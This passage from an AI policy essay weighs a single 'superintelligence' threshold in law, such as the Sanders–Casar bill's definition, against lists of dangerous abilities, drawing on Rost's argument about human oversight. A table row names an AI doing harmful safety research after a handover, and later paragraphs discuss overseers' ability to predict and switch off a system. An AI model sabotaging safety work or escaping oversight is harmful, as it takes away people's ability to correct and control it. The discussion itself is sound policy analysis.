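| Harmful safety research after a handover | Alignment research and predicting its own conduct | No; the weakness is part of the danger |

Anyone who asks only whether the system is superintelligent will get the same answer for every row. A strict definition is the most misleading, because a "no" might suggest that the system can't help make a weapon, and that ability doesn't depend on whether the system understands its own goals. The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill and the Accord's references to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are closer to Yudkowsky's approach than to a ban on one general level of intelligence.

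### The case for one threshold

Law and public debate may still need a single recognisable threshold. A short demand about superintelligence can attract 133,000 signatures, while a technical annex on laboratory advice and network intrusion would probably attract far fewer. Countries that negotiate a treaty also need to agree on what they are banning. The Sanders–Casar bill would require its new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligent AI, and a common name would help those talks begin.

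A list of abilities also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A system might stay just below the limits for hacking, persuasion and weapons knowledge, yet become dangerous by combining them. Someone who uses a general threshold can argue that a machine far beyond humanity at nearly everything needs special controls, even if nobody can yet describe how it would cause harm. This is a strong argument because people would struggle to predict everything a more intelligent system could do.

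Rost gives another reason to care about general ability. He argues that institutions for holding power to account rest on the assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Citizens can't judge whether an official's reasons are good if they can't follow them. In his imagined case, a superintelligence with authority over some area of public life fails four of his six tests for acceptable government for this reason. It tends to fail those four together because they all depend on human oversight.

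One weak domain would restore some of that parity. If overseers can predict the example system's conduct better than it can, they have a basis for deciding when to switch it off. They still couldn't judge most of its reasoning in the other nineteen domains, where it is far ahead of them. For Rost's purposes, the system is much closer to a complete superintelligence than to an ordinary official, so a threshold meant to mark the loss of human oversight would have to allow for some weak domains.

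An all-domains threshold would also be easy to evade. A company could escape a ban on AI that beats humans at everything by leaving its system bad at one thing. Neglecting alignment research would be enough, and would save money, but the ban would then exempt a system that was dangerous partly because of that weakness. The wording "essentially all" makes evasion harder, and so does the second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, although nobody can safely test whether an AI is capable of destroying humanity.

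Legislators can put the familiar word "superintelligence" in the title of a law and specify in the text which abilities trigger which duties, with a general clause for systems that are far ahead of humans in most domains. The public would still recognise the threshold as long as people associate the word with machines that far surpass them. Each company that uses the word for a chatbot or a data centre weakens that association.
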